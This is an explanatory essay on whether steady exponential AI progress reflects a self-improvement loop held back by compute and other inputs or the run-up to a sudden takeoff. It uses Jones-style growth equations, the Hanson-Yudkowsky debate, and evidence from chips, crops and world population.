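# Steady Exponential AI Progress: Bottlenecked Self-Improvement or the Prelude to a Sudden Takeoff?

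## What do the two pictures of AI progress claim?

People increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to build better AI. AI systems help write the code for their successors and run some of the experiments used to develop them, and the leading companies talk openly about handing over more of that work. This creates a self-improvement loop, in which more capable AI speeds up the research that makes the next AI more capable, whether or not people take part. Many measures of AI ability still look like steady exponential growth, growing by the same percentage in each period, even though one might expect the loop to make that percentage rise.

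There are two explanations for steady exponential progress. On the bottleneck view, the self-improvement loop is already at work, but a scarce input, such as computing power or time for experiments, limits its speed. Better AI then helps keep progress going without accelerating it much. On the takeoff view, the loop has not closed yet. People still do some of the essential steps, so research moves at their pace. Once AI can do every step, on this view, steady growth will give way to a sudden takeoff, a jump from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within days, months or at most about a year.

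Steady growth could mean that something limits the self-improvement loop, or only that the loop hasn't closed yet. The growth curve alone isn't enough to tell which, since both views are compatible with most of what has happened so far.

### From Good's argument to the foom debate

The British mathematician Irving John Good described the idea in 1962. He wrote of educating a machine, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical one, after which he expected an "explosive development in science". Later writers quote the version in his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and an intelligence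 explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

"Unquestionably" is too strong. Good's premises give a chain of ever better machines, but they leave open how much better each machine is than the last, and how long each one takes to build. If every generation gained half as much as the one before, the chain could go on forever and the total gain would still be modest. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make the same complaint as economists: no explosion need follow if ideas become harder to find, or if a bottleneck jams the loop. Good seems to have thought the steps would be short. He guessed that if anyone could build a machine of ordinary human ability, twice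 the money would probably buy ultraintelligence. (He also expected an interlude before then, in which the best intellectual work would come from people and machines in close partnership. That is not a bad description of the present.)

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later popularised, and perhaps coined, the term "recursive self-improvement". In late 2008 he and the economist Robin Hanson argued about the idea in a long series of blog posts, which became the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly.

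Yudkowsky argued that the processes driving progress so far have themselves stayed mostly fixed. Natural selection improved animals, but the animals did not improve natural selection, apart from rare events such as the invention of sex. Human brains improved technology but stayed much the same themselves. An AI that rewrites its own thinking would remove that fixed part. He compared this to reinvesting the returns from a bond, which makes them grow exponentially instead of linearly. If a process is already exponential without such reinvestment, he argued, adding it should make growth either peter out or shoot upwards. Steady exponential growth would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, a narrow possibility he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole". Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was exponential with human engineers doing the research,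 and he thought "it would be really odd if it stayed exponential" once the improving computers did the research instead.

Hanson based his reply on the study of economic growth. Tools have always helped to improve other tools, and his test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better ones. The team produced the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it did not displace anyone, and it dispersed after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson explained this by arguing that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones accumulate across a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough, because too little of the team's output quickly improved the team itself.

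Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and he understood Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%. Hanson still expected rapid change. A 2008 article of his, which Cunningham (2026) excerpts in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes the world economy going from doubling about every fifteen years to doubling every week to month. Much of the disagreement was about whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else, and how reliable a guide past growth is.

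Yudkowsky's picture also included bottlenecks. In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, one of the posts in the debate, he granted that most AIs would not take off, and that a process applied to itself "can bottleneck for a billion years" if its output is flat or bounded. His example was the self-optimising compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions and can be run on its own code, but gains little lasting improvement from it. He thought the middle case, in which a self-improving system continues at roughly the usual pace, was very unlikely, whereas the bottleneck view holds that it is the normal one.

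Both camps have moved since. Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be copies of human brains, and machine learning got there much faster than brain scanning. As Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* tells it, the gradualist case passed to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who restated it in 2018. By Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, so even the "slow" takeoff is a huge acceleration, only one with some warning. Expectations on the other side have become less extreme. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, few people still think that a takeoff could happen overnight, because experiments and training runs take time, but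 a scale of months remains a live possibility. (Yudkowsky had said in 2008 that a foom lasting two years would do for his argument.)

Some gradualists also argue that AI has been contributing to its own improvement for years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites an AI method that found better ways to train neural networks in 2016, another that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022, and more recent AI that writes code for new AI systems and runs experiments to improve them. If these count as self-improvement, it has been going on for about a decade without causing a sudden jump. This is weak evidence for the bottleneck view, because small contributions should have small effects under either view, and hardly anyone who expects a sudden takeoff expected faster matrix multiplication to cause one.

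### What AI progress is made of

How capable a new model is depends largely on its training compute (the amount of calculation used to train it), the data it learns from, and the efficiency of its algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency (A) is the factor by which the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen since a starting year. According to Cunningham and colleagues, matching the skill of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, at predicting text took 700 times less training compute by 2026 because of better algorithms. Training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute, so a laboratory that uses ten times the compute with algorithms three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute.

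Human researchers develop better algorithms, increasingly with the help of AI systems, which need computing power of their own to run. Researchers also need experiment compute, the computing power for testing ideas, which is separate from what they use to train or run the finished model. Experiments need a lot of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Progress feeds back on itself because higher algorithmic efficiency makes AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find the next algorithmic improvement.

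In a slower loop, better AI earns more revenue, which buys chips and data. But much of the growth in chips and staff does not depend on AI doing any research. A laboratory that doubled its computers and researchers every year could make exponential progress without any self-improvement, so a steep curve alone does not show that the self-improvement loop is strong.

The output is harder to measure, because capability has no natural unit. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reports that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that models come so close to full marks that the test can no longer separate them. It therefore built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes as a composite of nearly 40 benchmarks. The index uses item response theory, which educational testers devised to compare students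 who had sat different exams. Epoch AI uses it to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty from the same set of results. This allows two models to be compared even if they have never taken the same test, provided that other results link their scores.

Epoch AI chose the ECI scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's, at its medium setting, at 150. The scale has no meaningful zero, so a model that scores 150 is not "15% more capable" than one that scores 130, just as 23 degrees Celsius is not 15% hotter than 20. Steady progress on ECI means gaining the same number of points each year. Whether that amounts to exponential growth depends on how much capability one assumes a point represents.

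The time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR, does have a natural unit, which is human working time. It is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model takes. On this measure, steady progress means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

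Neither measure tracks the ability to improve AI, which matters most to the loop. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI might become very good at optimising algorithms, where it is easy to check whether a change has worked, while improving much less across the broad range of economically useful tasks.

### The shapes of growth

A one-line equation covers most of the shapes in dispute:

dA/dt = kA^p

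The left side is the speed at which A rises. The constant k sets the initial speed, and the exponent p determines how strongly the speed depends on the current level of A. Economists would call p an elasticity, the percentage change in the speed caused by a one percent change in A. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, so the percentage growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If p is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed, so A still rises but its percentage growth rate falls. If p is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, so growth is faster than exponential.

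The table starts each case at A = 1 with k = 0.7 a year.

| Exponent p | A after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 2.5 years | First three doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (slower than exponential) | 1.38 | 1.82 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 14, 20 and 28 months |
| 1 (exponential) | 1.42 | 2.01 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 12, 12 and 12 months |
| 1.5 (faster than exponential) | 1.47 | 2.37 | 11.1 | 64 | 10, 7 and 5 months |

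After six months the highest figure is only about 6% above the lowest, a gap that measurement noise could easily hide. After two years the highest is nearly four times the lowest. With p at 1.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 2.86 years, and the curve reaches infinity at that point. This is called singular growth. Probably nobody in the field thinks a real quantity would reach infinity, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes clear. Some limit would slow the growth first, though perhaps only after A had risen by many orders of magnitude.

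Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time, so a forecast of accelerating progress is not necessarily a forecast of a singularity. The same paper gives the example dA/dt = A log(A), where the growth rate equals the logarithm of A. Starting from 2, with time in years, A reaches about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, but it is finite at every date.

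The equation leaves out growth in outside inputs, and the two views differ mainly over the role of those inputs. If more researchers and chips are added every year, A can grow exponentially even with p well below 1. Older industries, from farming to semiconductors, have grown steadily in much this way, and on the bottleneck view AI is doing the same with some help from its own products. The takeoff view depends on self-sustaining acceleration, meaning a growth rate that keeps rising while human labour, compute and other outside inputs are held fixed, which requires p above 1.

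The takeoff picture does not require p to be above 1 today. The exponent can change, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that it would. Full automation might raise it, and a new bottleneck might later lower it again, in which case growth would speed up and then slow. If the loop has not yet closed, AI research could stay in the table's first or second row for years and move to the third when people are no longer needed. A curve fitted to past data would not reveal a change that had not happened yet.

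### Three meanings of "recursive self-improvement"

Some of the argument about whether recursive self-improvement has begun is only about what the term means. Whitfill and Cunningham of METR found that everyone uses it for some feedback from AI capabilities to AI improvement, but that people agree on nothing more. Some, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply it to any such feedback. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic use it to mean an AI that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Clark has also used it more loosely. Cunningham quotes him distinguishing this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which the laboratories' productivity merely compounds. Computer scientists use the term in yet another way. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues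 (2026) ask whether a system has improved the mechanism that produces its later improvements, since an agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at improving itself.

AI progress could meet one of these definitions without meeting another. If AI tools gave a laboratory's researchers a one-time 20% speedup, there would be feedback but no lasting acceleration and nothing like autonomy. If AI did all of the research, but each new idea was so much harder to find than the last that progress slowed down, Favaro and Clark's condition would hold and Lambert's would fail. Growth could also accelerate while people still did a few of the steps, which would meet Lambert's condition but not Favaro and Clark's. Someone who says that recursive self-improvement is here and someone who says it is years away may therefore agree on all the facts and only be using different definitions.

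In the simplest version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, the exponent p measures how strongly algorithmic progress feeds back into further progress. It is the sum of two effects. The first is the direct effect of past algorithmic progress, which is usually well below 1 because ideas get harder to find. The second runs through AI, because better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI speeds up algorithmic research. Its size is the product of the elasticities of those two steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% more algorithmic efficiency makes AI 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capability speeds up algorithmic research by 0.8%. The effect through AI is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Adding a direct effect of 0.3 gives a p of 0.7, so the growth rate would fall if outside inputs stayed fixed. If 1% more capability sped up research by 1.6% instead, p would be 1.1, and progress would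 accelerate even with those inputs fixed. Whitfill and Cunningham regard the effect of AI capability on algorithmic research as the most uncertain link in the model.

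## Why would a bottlenecked self-improvement process grow exponentially?

A bottlenecked process can keep growing if the scarce input is itself growing. If the computing power for AI research rises by the same percentage every year, a self-improvement loop that depends on it can also settle into steady exponential growth, at a rate that follows from a short equation.

The idea circulates informally. The forum post *examples of ai increasing ai progress* argued that recursive self-improvement had already begun and that slow human steps were preventing a sudden takeoff. A commenter added that gradualists expect it to "continue to be well modeled by exponential growth". Neither explains why the growth would be exponential. Economists who study innovation worked out an explanation for human researchers in the 1990s.

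### Jones's equation

An influential group of growth models from the early 1990s assumed that the percentage growth rate of technology was proportional to the number of researchers. Doubling the researchers would double the growth rate permanently, so in a growing population economic growth should keep accelerating. The economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts this, and he proposed a modified model. Its central equation, in the notation that AI researchers now use, is:

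dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the economy's stock of ideas in Jones's model and algorithmic efficiency in the AI version. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) sets the overall productivity of research.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. It is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ = 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ = 0.5.

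The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. At β = 1, a constant research effort adds the same absolute amount to A every year, so the percentage growth rate falls. Adding 1 is 10% growth when A is 10, but only 5% when A is 20.

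To find the long-run growth rate, divide both sides of the equation by A. The percentage growth rate of A, written g, is then δL^λ/A^β. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, the top of that fraction grows at rate λn. The bottom grows at rate βg, because progress makes further progress harder. The growth rate g therefore rises whenever λn is larger than βg and falls whenever it is smaller, so it moves towards the value at which the two are equal:

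g = λn/β

With β = 1, λ = 0.5 and researchers growing at 20% a year, A settles at 10% a year. These formulas assume continuous compounding, so 20% a year means doubling about every three and a half years. Once A has doubled, research must produce twice as much to keep the same percentage growth. With λ at 0.5, that takes four times as many researchers. The workforce therefore has to double twice for each doubling of A, so A grows half as fast.

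A one-off boost to research does not permanently change this rate. Suppose a new tool doubles everyone's useful work overnight. Growth jumps from 10% to about 14% a year, then drifts back towards 10% as the easier discoveries run out. A ends up 41% higher than it would have been, but it grows no faster. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, makes the same point about economic policy: moving a larger share of the workforce into research makes a country richer in the long run without raising its long-run growth rate. AI tools could therefore help researchers a good deal without permanently raising the growth rate. A series of such tools, arriving every year or two, might look like the ordinary trend.

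### Letting AI do the research

In Jones's equation, better technology does not create more researchers. In AI research it can, because a more efficient AI system needs less computing power, and the same computers can then run more copies of it. If AI does all the research, the amount of research labour is the available compute multiplied by efficiency:

L = C × A

Toby Ord of Oxford University makes this substitution in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. It gives:

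dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent on A has risen from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β. This exponent, p, determines whether growth slows or accelerates when outside inputs stay fixed. It is above 1 when λ is greater than β, that is, when the returns ratio λ/β is above 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the same threshold for singular growth.

Below the threshold, growth would slow down if compute stayed fixed. Now let compute grow at a constant rate c. Research labour then grows at c + g, because both compute and efficiency add to it. The balance becomes λ(c + g) = βg, and the steady growth rate is:

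g = λc/(β − λ)

The table compares the two cases, with β = 1 and with researchers or compute growing at 20% a year.

| λ | People do the research | AI does the research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6% a year (doubling in 11.6 years) | 9% a year (8.1 years) |
| 0.5 | 10% a year (6.9 years) | 20% a year (3.5 years) |
| 0.8 | 16% a year (4.3 years) | 80% a year (10 months) |
| 0.9 | 18% a year (3.9 years) | 180% a year (5 months) |
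| 1 | 20% a year (3.5 years) | no steady rate |

Setting β at 1 loses nothing here, because the steady rates depend only on the ratio of λ to β.

In the row for λ = 0.5, research labour must still quadruple each time A doubles. But when AI does the research, doubling A also doubles the research labour, because the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Compute only has to double to supply the rest, so A grows as fast as compute. At λ = 0.8, labour must grow by a factor of about 2.4 for each doubling of A. The doubling supplies a factor of 2, so compute has to grow by only 19%, which takes about ten months at 20% a year.

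The self-improvement loop therefore multiplies the growth of compute. At λ = 0.5 it turns 20% growth in compute into 20% growth in efficiency, at λ = 0.8 into 80%, and at λ = 0.9 into 180%. Growth is exponential in each case. A bottlenecked loop can still be fast, and most people would call a doubling time of five months an explosion, even though the percentage growth rate would never rise.

When λ equals β, each doubling of A supplies all the extra labour that the next doubling needs. With fixed compute, growth would be exactly exponential. With growing compute, there is more labour than the next doubling needs, so the growth rate keeps rising without levelling off. In the last row of the table, growth that started at 20% a year would reach about 150% after ten years and more than 1,000% after twenty. A would still be finite at every date. If λ is greater than β, growth is singular, even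 with fixed compute.

After AI takes over the research, growth also takes time to reach its new rate. Suppose that λ is 0.8 and that AI replaces the human researchers all at once, initially supplying the same amount of research labour. Growth rises from 16% a year to 29% after five years, 44% after ten and 69% after twenty, and eventually levels off at 80%. Rising growth rates are therefore weaker evidence for the takeoff view than they look, because a loop approaching a faster steady rate produces them too.

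The formula L = C × A makes the strong assumption that many weak researchers are equal to a few strong ones. Tadepalli objects that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If some research problems need better researchers and not just more of them, efficiency gains alone will not solve them, and the formula overstates the strength of the feedback loop. The formula may also understate it, because it describes an explosion in the amount of labour and leaves out any rise in the labour's intelligence. Ord notes this omission in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and so regards the model as something of a lower bound. The formula also leaves out experiment compute, which labour may be unable to replace.

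### The coincidence objection

Yudkowsky's "soft-takeoff keyhole" argument held that steady exponential growth would be a remarkable coincidence for a self-improving system. The mathematics supports him if outside inputs are fixed, because growth is then exponential only when p is exactly 1, which economists call a knife-edge case. Tadepalli finds the same pattern in a more detailed model, in which AI takes over research tasks one by one while compute and staff stay fixed. Growth slows if the parameters are below a threshold, accelerates if they are above it, and settles at a constant rate only if they are exactly at it.

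There is no known reason why duplicated effort and the difficulty of finding ideas should cancel so precisely. If AI were already improving itself in a closed loop, progress should therefore be visibly slowing down or speeding up. Someone who holds the takeoff view can conclude from steady growth that people still do the essential work.

But AI research has never been a closed loop, because laboratories have kept adding chips and staff. With compute growing at a constant rate, λ no longer has to take a precise value, since any value between zero and β leads to steady exponential growth. Small differences in the parameters change how fast A grows but not the shape of the curve. In the example above, a λ of 0.50 gives growth of 20% a year, and a λ of 0.51 gives about 21%.

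Economists had much the same argument about ordinary growth. Jones pointed out that the early models gave steady growth with a constant population only because they assumed that past discoveries help current research by exactly the right amount. Some later models allowed for a growing population, but they also had to assume that the number of different products grows in exact proportion to it. Jones combined the models into a general one and found that, apart from these special cases, growth either explodes or ends up proportional to population growth. The second outcome holds for a broad range of parameter values, though Jones added that nobody could say which model best describes long-run growth without estimating those values.

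One could reply that this only moves the coincidence from the exponent to the input. Population tends to grow exponentially because more people have more children. The reasons for compute growth are less simple. Chips get cheaper and better, and companies spend more on them each year, partly because they expect more revenue from AI. That expectation makes compute less of an outside input than it is in the equation. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model this as an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. They find that growth becomes explosive if this loop and the technological one are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

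With λ still at 0.5 and β at 1, compute growth of 20% a year makes A grow steadily at 20% a year. If each 1% rise in A also brings in 0.5% more compute on top of that growth, A's steady growth rate doubles to 40%. If each 1% rise brings in 1% more compute, A has no steady growth rate, even though λ is only half of β. The range of cases that produce steady growth therefore narrows as AI progress brings in more of its own inputs.

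It is unclear how far this has gone. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but outside investment still pays for most of their spending. This supports treating compute as an outside input for now. But the investors are betting on future AI progress, so their money is not independent of it.

Richer models can also lose the smoothness. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) adds physical capital to a Jones-style economy and allows existing knowledge to help or hinder further discovery. Long-run growth still depends on population growth, but under some conditions the innovation process itself produces instability and cycles. A growing input makes a steady exponential likely over a broad range of cases without guaranteeing it. (There is at least one other route to exponential growth: a loop with a minimum generation time, if each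 pass multiplies A by the same factor.)

### When the inputs stop growing

On this explanation, a loop below the threshold keeps growing exponentially only while its outside inputs do. The steady rate λc/(β − λ) is proportional to c, so if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of A eventually halves too. If compute levels off, the growth rate of A gradually falls towards zero.

Growth slows gradually once compute stops growing. In the example with λ = 0.5, efficiency growth falls from 20% a year to 10% after ten years and 6.7% after twenty. With λ = 0.8, it falls from 80% to 44% after five years and 31% after ten. AI systems keep making discoveries and A keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

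In this model, a self-improving system sustains its growth no better than a human workforce when outside growth stops. Starting from its steady rate, the growth rate of A halves after 1/(λc) years, and the formula for human researchers is the same with n in place of c. The self-improvement loop makes growth faster while compute is growing, but it doesn't slow the proportional decline once compute stops growing.

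The actual inputs to AI have grown much faster than 20% a year. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. They also cite estimates that the training compute of notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, although data since 2024 are scarce. When inputs grow this fast, the model adjusts faster in both directions. If research compute had been growing 3.3-fold a year and then levelled off, the growth rate of A would halve within about twenty months at λ = 0.5 and within about a year at λ = 0.8.

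Growth in AI capability would probably slow sooner than that, because it depends on training compute as well as efficiency. If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, both within the range of published estimates, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. If training compute then levels off, that growth falls to threefold immediately, and falls further as algorithmic progress slows. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If a gain in efficiency raises the score as much as an equal gain in compute, as they assume, the yearly increase in the score would drop from about 16 points to about 7, and then shrink further. The drop would be sharper if better algorithms help mainly in larger training runs, as some evidence suggests.

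No input can keep tripling every year for long. If spending on AI started at 1% of world output and tripled every year, it would exceed all of world output in just over four years. Cheaper chips can delay this limit for a time by letting compute grow faster than spending. Cunningham and colleagues list power supply, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits. They also cite a count showing that developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

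If limited feedback and growing inputs explain today's steady progress, then progress should slow within a few years of a lasting slowdown in the growth of compute and staff. Supporters of the bottleneck view do not always state this implication. If progress kept its pace for much longer, either the feedback loop would have to be stronger than the view allows, or some other input would have to be compensating for the slowdown.

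### The same growth rate from different loops

Jones's equation shows that steady exponential growth is compatible with real self-improvement, even with AI doing all of the research, but it does not show that the loop will always be weak. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses the same family of models to argue the opposite case, that they generally produce explosive growth once an economy can reinvest its output to make more labour, as it could with AI workers. Which case applies depends on the values of λ and β, and published estimates of their ratio for AI differ, with some above one and some below.

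Past growth does not settle the question either, because AI now does some of the research and people do the rest. Let s be AI's share of research effort, so that 1% more AI labour raises total effort by s% and 1% more human labour raises it by (1 − s)%. Suppose β is 1 and compute, human staff and A all grow at 20% a year. Each row of the table fits these assumptions equally well.

| AI's share of research today | λ needed to explain 20% growth | Steady growth after full automation |
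|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none: the rate keeps rising |
| 25% | 0.8 | 80% a year |
| 50% | 0.67 | 40% a year |
| 100% | 0.5 | 20% a year |

In the bottom row, AI already does all the research, so further automation would add nothing to the loop. This is the purest form of the bottleneck view. In the top row, AI contributes nothing yet, and progress is fast because extra researchers are very productive. Replacing them with AI would push the loop to its threshold. The better AI already is at research, the less of today's growth is due to human researchers, and the less full automation would add.

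In the top row's case, there would be more warning if people left the process slowly. If AI's share of the research rose slowly enough for growth to settle at each stage, the growth rate would reach 40% a year when AI did half of the research and 200% when it did nine-tenths. If AI took over all of the research within a few months, the growth rate would have little time to rise before the last people left.

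## Did earlier technologies that helped improve themselves grow this way?

Engineers have used computers to design better computer chips for decades. Nobody could place a billion transistors by hand, so software running on earlier generations of chips lays out the circuits, simulates them and checks them for errors. This is a self-improvement loop, although people have always been part of it. If such loops naturally speed up, we should see it in the history of chips.

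### Computer chips

Chips improved at a steady pace instead. From 1971 into the 2010s, the number of transistors on a processor doubled about every two years, which is 35% a year with continuous compounding. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measured how much research it took to sustain that rate.

They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. Research budgets pay for equipment as well as people, so they counted the number of researchers each year's spending could have hired at the average income of a university graduate. For chips, they added up the spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, and used patent records to separate chip research from other work.

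By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the same rate, so research productivity fell 18-fold, halving about every ten years. If productivity had held steady, chips would have improved 18 times as fast. The most cautious count of spending still gives an eightfold fall. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold fall, but in 1971 Intel was a young company with 0.4% of the industry's research spending. Better design software presumably helped the engineers, but not enough to offset the growing difficulty of the work.

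Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the study, objects that the early and late doublings are not comparable. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense, so the next doubling would add about 32 million times as many transistors as the first had. The objection is fair if "harder" refers to transistors added per researcher, a measure of productivity that rose more than 100,000-fold between 1971 and 2014. Bloom and colleagues instead count a given percentage improvement as one idea, whatever the starting point, and they grant that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Their percentage measure is the right one for the dispute about AI, which is about exponential growth.

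The same figures also give some support to the takeoff view. Between 1971 and 2014 chip density doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled about four times. In Jones's equation, that makes the returns ratio λ/β about 5, far above the threshold of 1 at which a technology that did all its own research would accelerate. If computers already supplied some of the research effort, the true ratio was lower. Assuming their contribution grew in line with density, the ratio was about 2.5 if they supplied a quarter of the effort and 1.7 if they supplied half.

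Weak returns to research therefore cannot explain why chips improved so steadily. A better explanation is that denser chips did not create more chip engineers, and that companies expanded their research at a steady rate. If computers had been able to do all the work, each generation might have arrived sooner than the last, as in a model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. But that is a big assumption, because research spending also paid for laboratories and materials, which denser chips do not replace.

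### Crops, medicines and the American economy

Chips are unusual. Bloom and colleagues applied the same method to several other fields, some of which are in the table. The returns ratios use their assumption that λ is 1.

| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | Returns ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 5 |
| Corn seed | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 0.14 |
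| Wheat seed | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 0.15 |
| New medicines | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold | not available |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 0.3 |

For medicines, the study counts newly approved drugs instead of measuring a growth rate, so it gives no returns ratio. In the other four fields, growth would have slowed if the number of researchers had stayed constant. Chips needed the least extra research for each doubling and corn the most.

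The general decline had some exceptions. Cotton research became slightly more productive if one includes work on pesticides and other crop protection, and cancer research saved more lives per study until the mid-1980s, before its productivity fell. Research productivity fell at more than 85% of the publicly traded American companies sampled. According to the blog Nintil, Boeing and Hünermund used the same method in a 2020 follow-up and found that research productivity had also fallen outside the United States.

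Research seems to be getting less productive across the American economy as a whole, even when the figures include new fields that open up as older ones are exhausted, as electric power followed steam. Bloom and colleagues calculate that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep the same rate of growth.

### When more ideas meant more people

For most of history, the world economy had a feedback loop that the chip industry lacked, in which new ideas led to more people, who could then have more ideas. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) models this loop. In the model, land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less output than the one before. When income per person rises above a certain level, the population grows until income falls back to that level. Better technology therefore increases the population but leaves living standards where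 they were.

Kremer also assumed that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and that anyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people then make technology grow twice as fast. Since population grows in proportion to technology, this gives:

dN/dt = kN²

N is the population and k is a constant. Doubling the population doubles its percentage growth rate, so this is singular growth. Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back a million years. A few of them appear here with the doubling times they imply.

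| Date | World population | Growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 125,000 | 0.0003% | 233,000 years |
| 5000 BC | 5 million | 0.03% | 2,100 years |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.06% | 1,200 years |
| 1700 | 610 million | 0.33% | 210 years |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 83 years |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 34 years |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 38 years |

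Across 37 periods, population grew about half a percentage point faster for each extra billion people, and population size alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. This correlation could also arise if technology had sped up for reasons unrelated to population, so Kremer compared regions that had no contact with one another. He found that those with more land, and so more people to begin with, had made faster technological progress.

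The early numbers are partly guesses based on archaeology, and a single formula may not fit the whole period. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko refitted the curve to population data from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found slow exponential growth at first, then a gradual acceleration, with the kind of growth Kremer described starting only around 1700. By both Kremer's and Yakovenko's accounts, growth was faster than exponential for a very long time.

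In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended a similar curve into the future and calculated that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, explains that the exact day was a joke (it was von Foerster's birthday) and that the calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The curve itself was serious, and it predicted world population fairly well until about 1993, but then it went badly wrong. By the end of 2025 it had the population doubling every six months, according to Shendruk (2026) in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. The actual population has only recently passed 8 billion, and many governments now worry about low birth rates.

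### Why the acceleration stopped

Kremer's fuller model explains the change without any shortage of food or land. Population can grow only so fast, and once technology improved faster than that, income per person began to rise. Rising incomes at first meant more surviving children, but once incomes were high enough, people chose to have fewer. Population growth then slowed even though technology kept improving.

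A more general version of the model shows how large this change was. It uses Jones's equation, with the whole population as research labour. Kremer's estimates amount to λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6. His λ is above 1 because larger populations allow more specialisation and more exchange of ideas, which in his estimates outweighs any duplicated effort. While the loop was intact, 1% better technology supported about 3% more people, who sped up invention by 3 × 1.2 = 3.6%. The direct effect of past technology on new technology added another 0.4%, so the exponent p was 4, well above the threshold of 1. When better technology no longer led to more people, p fell to 0.4.

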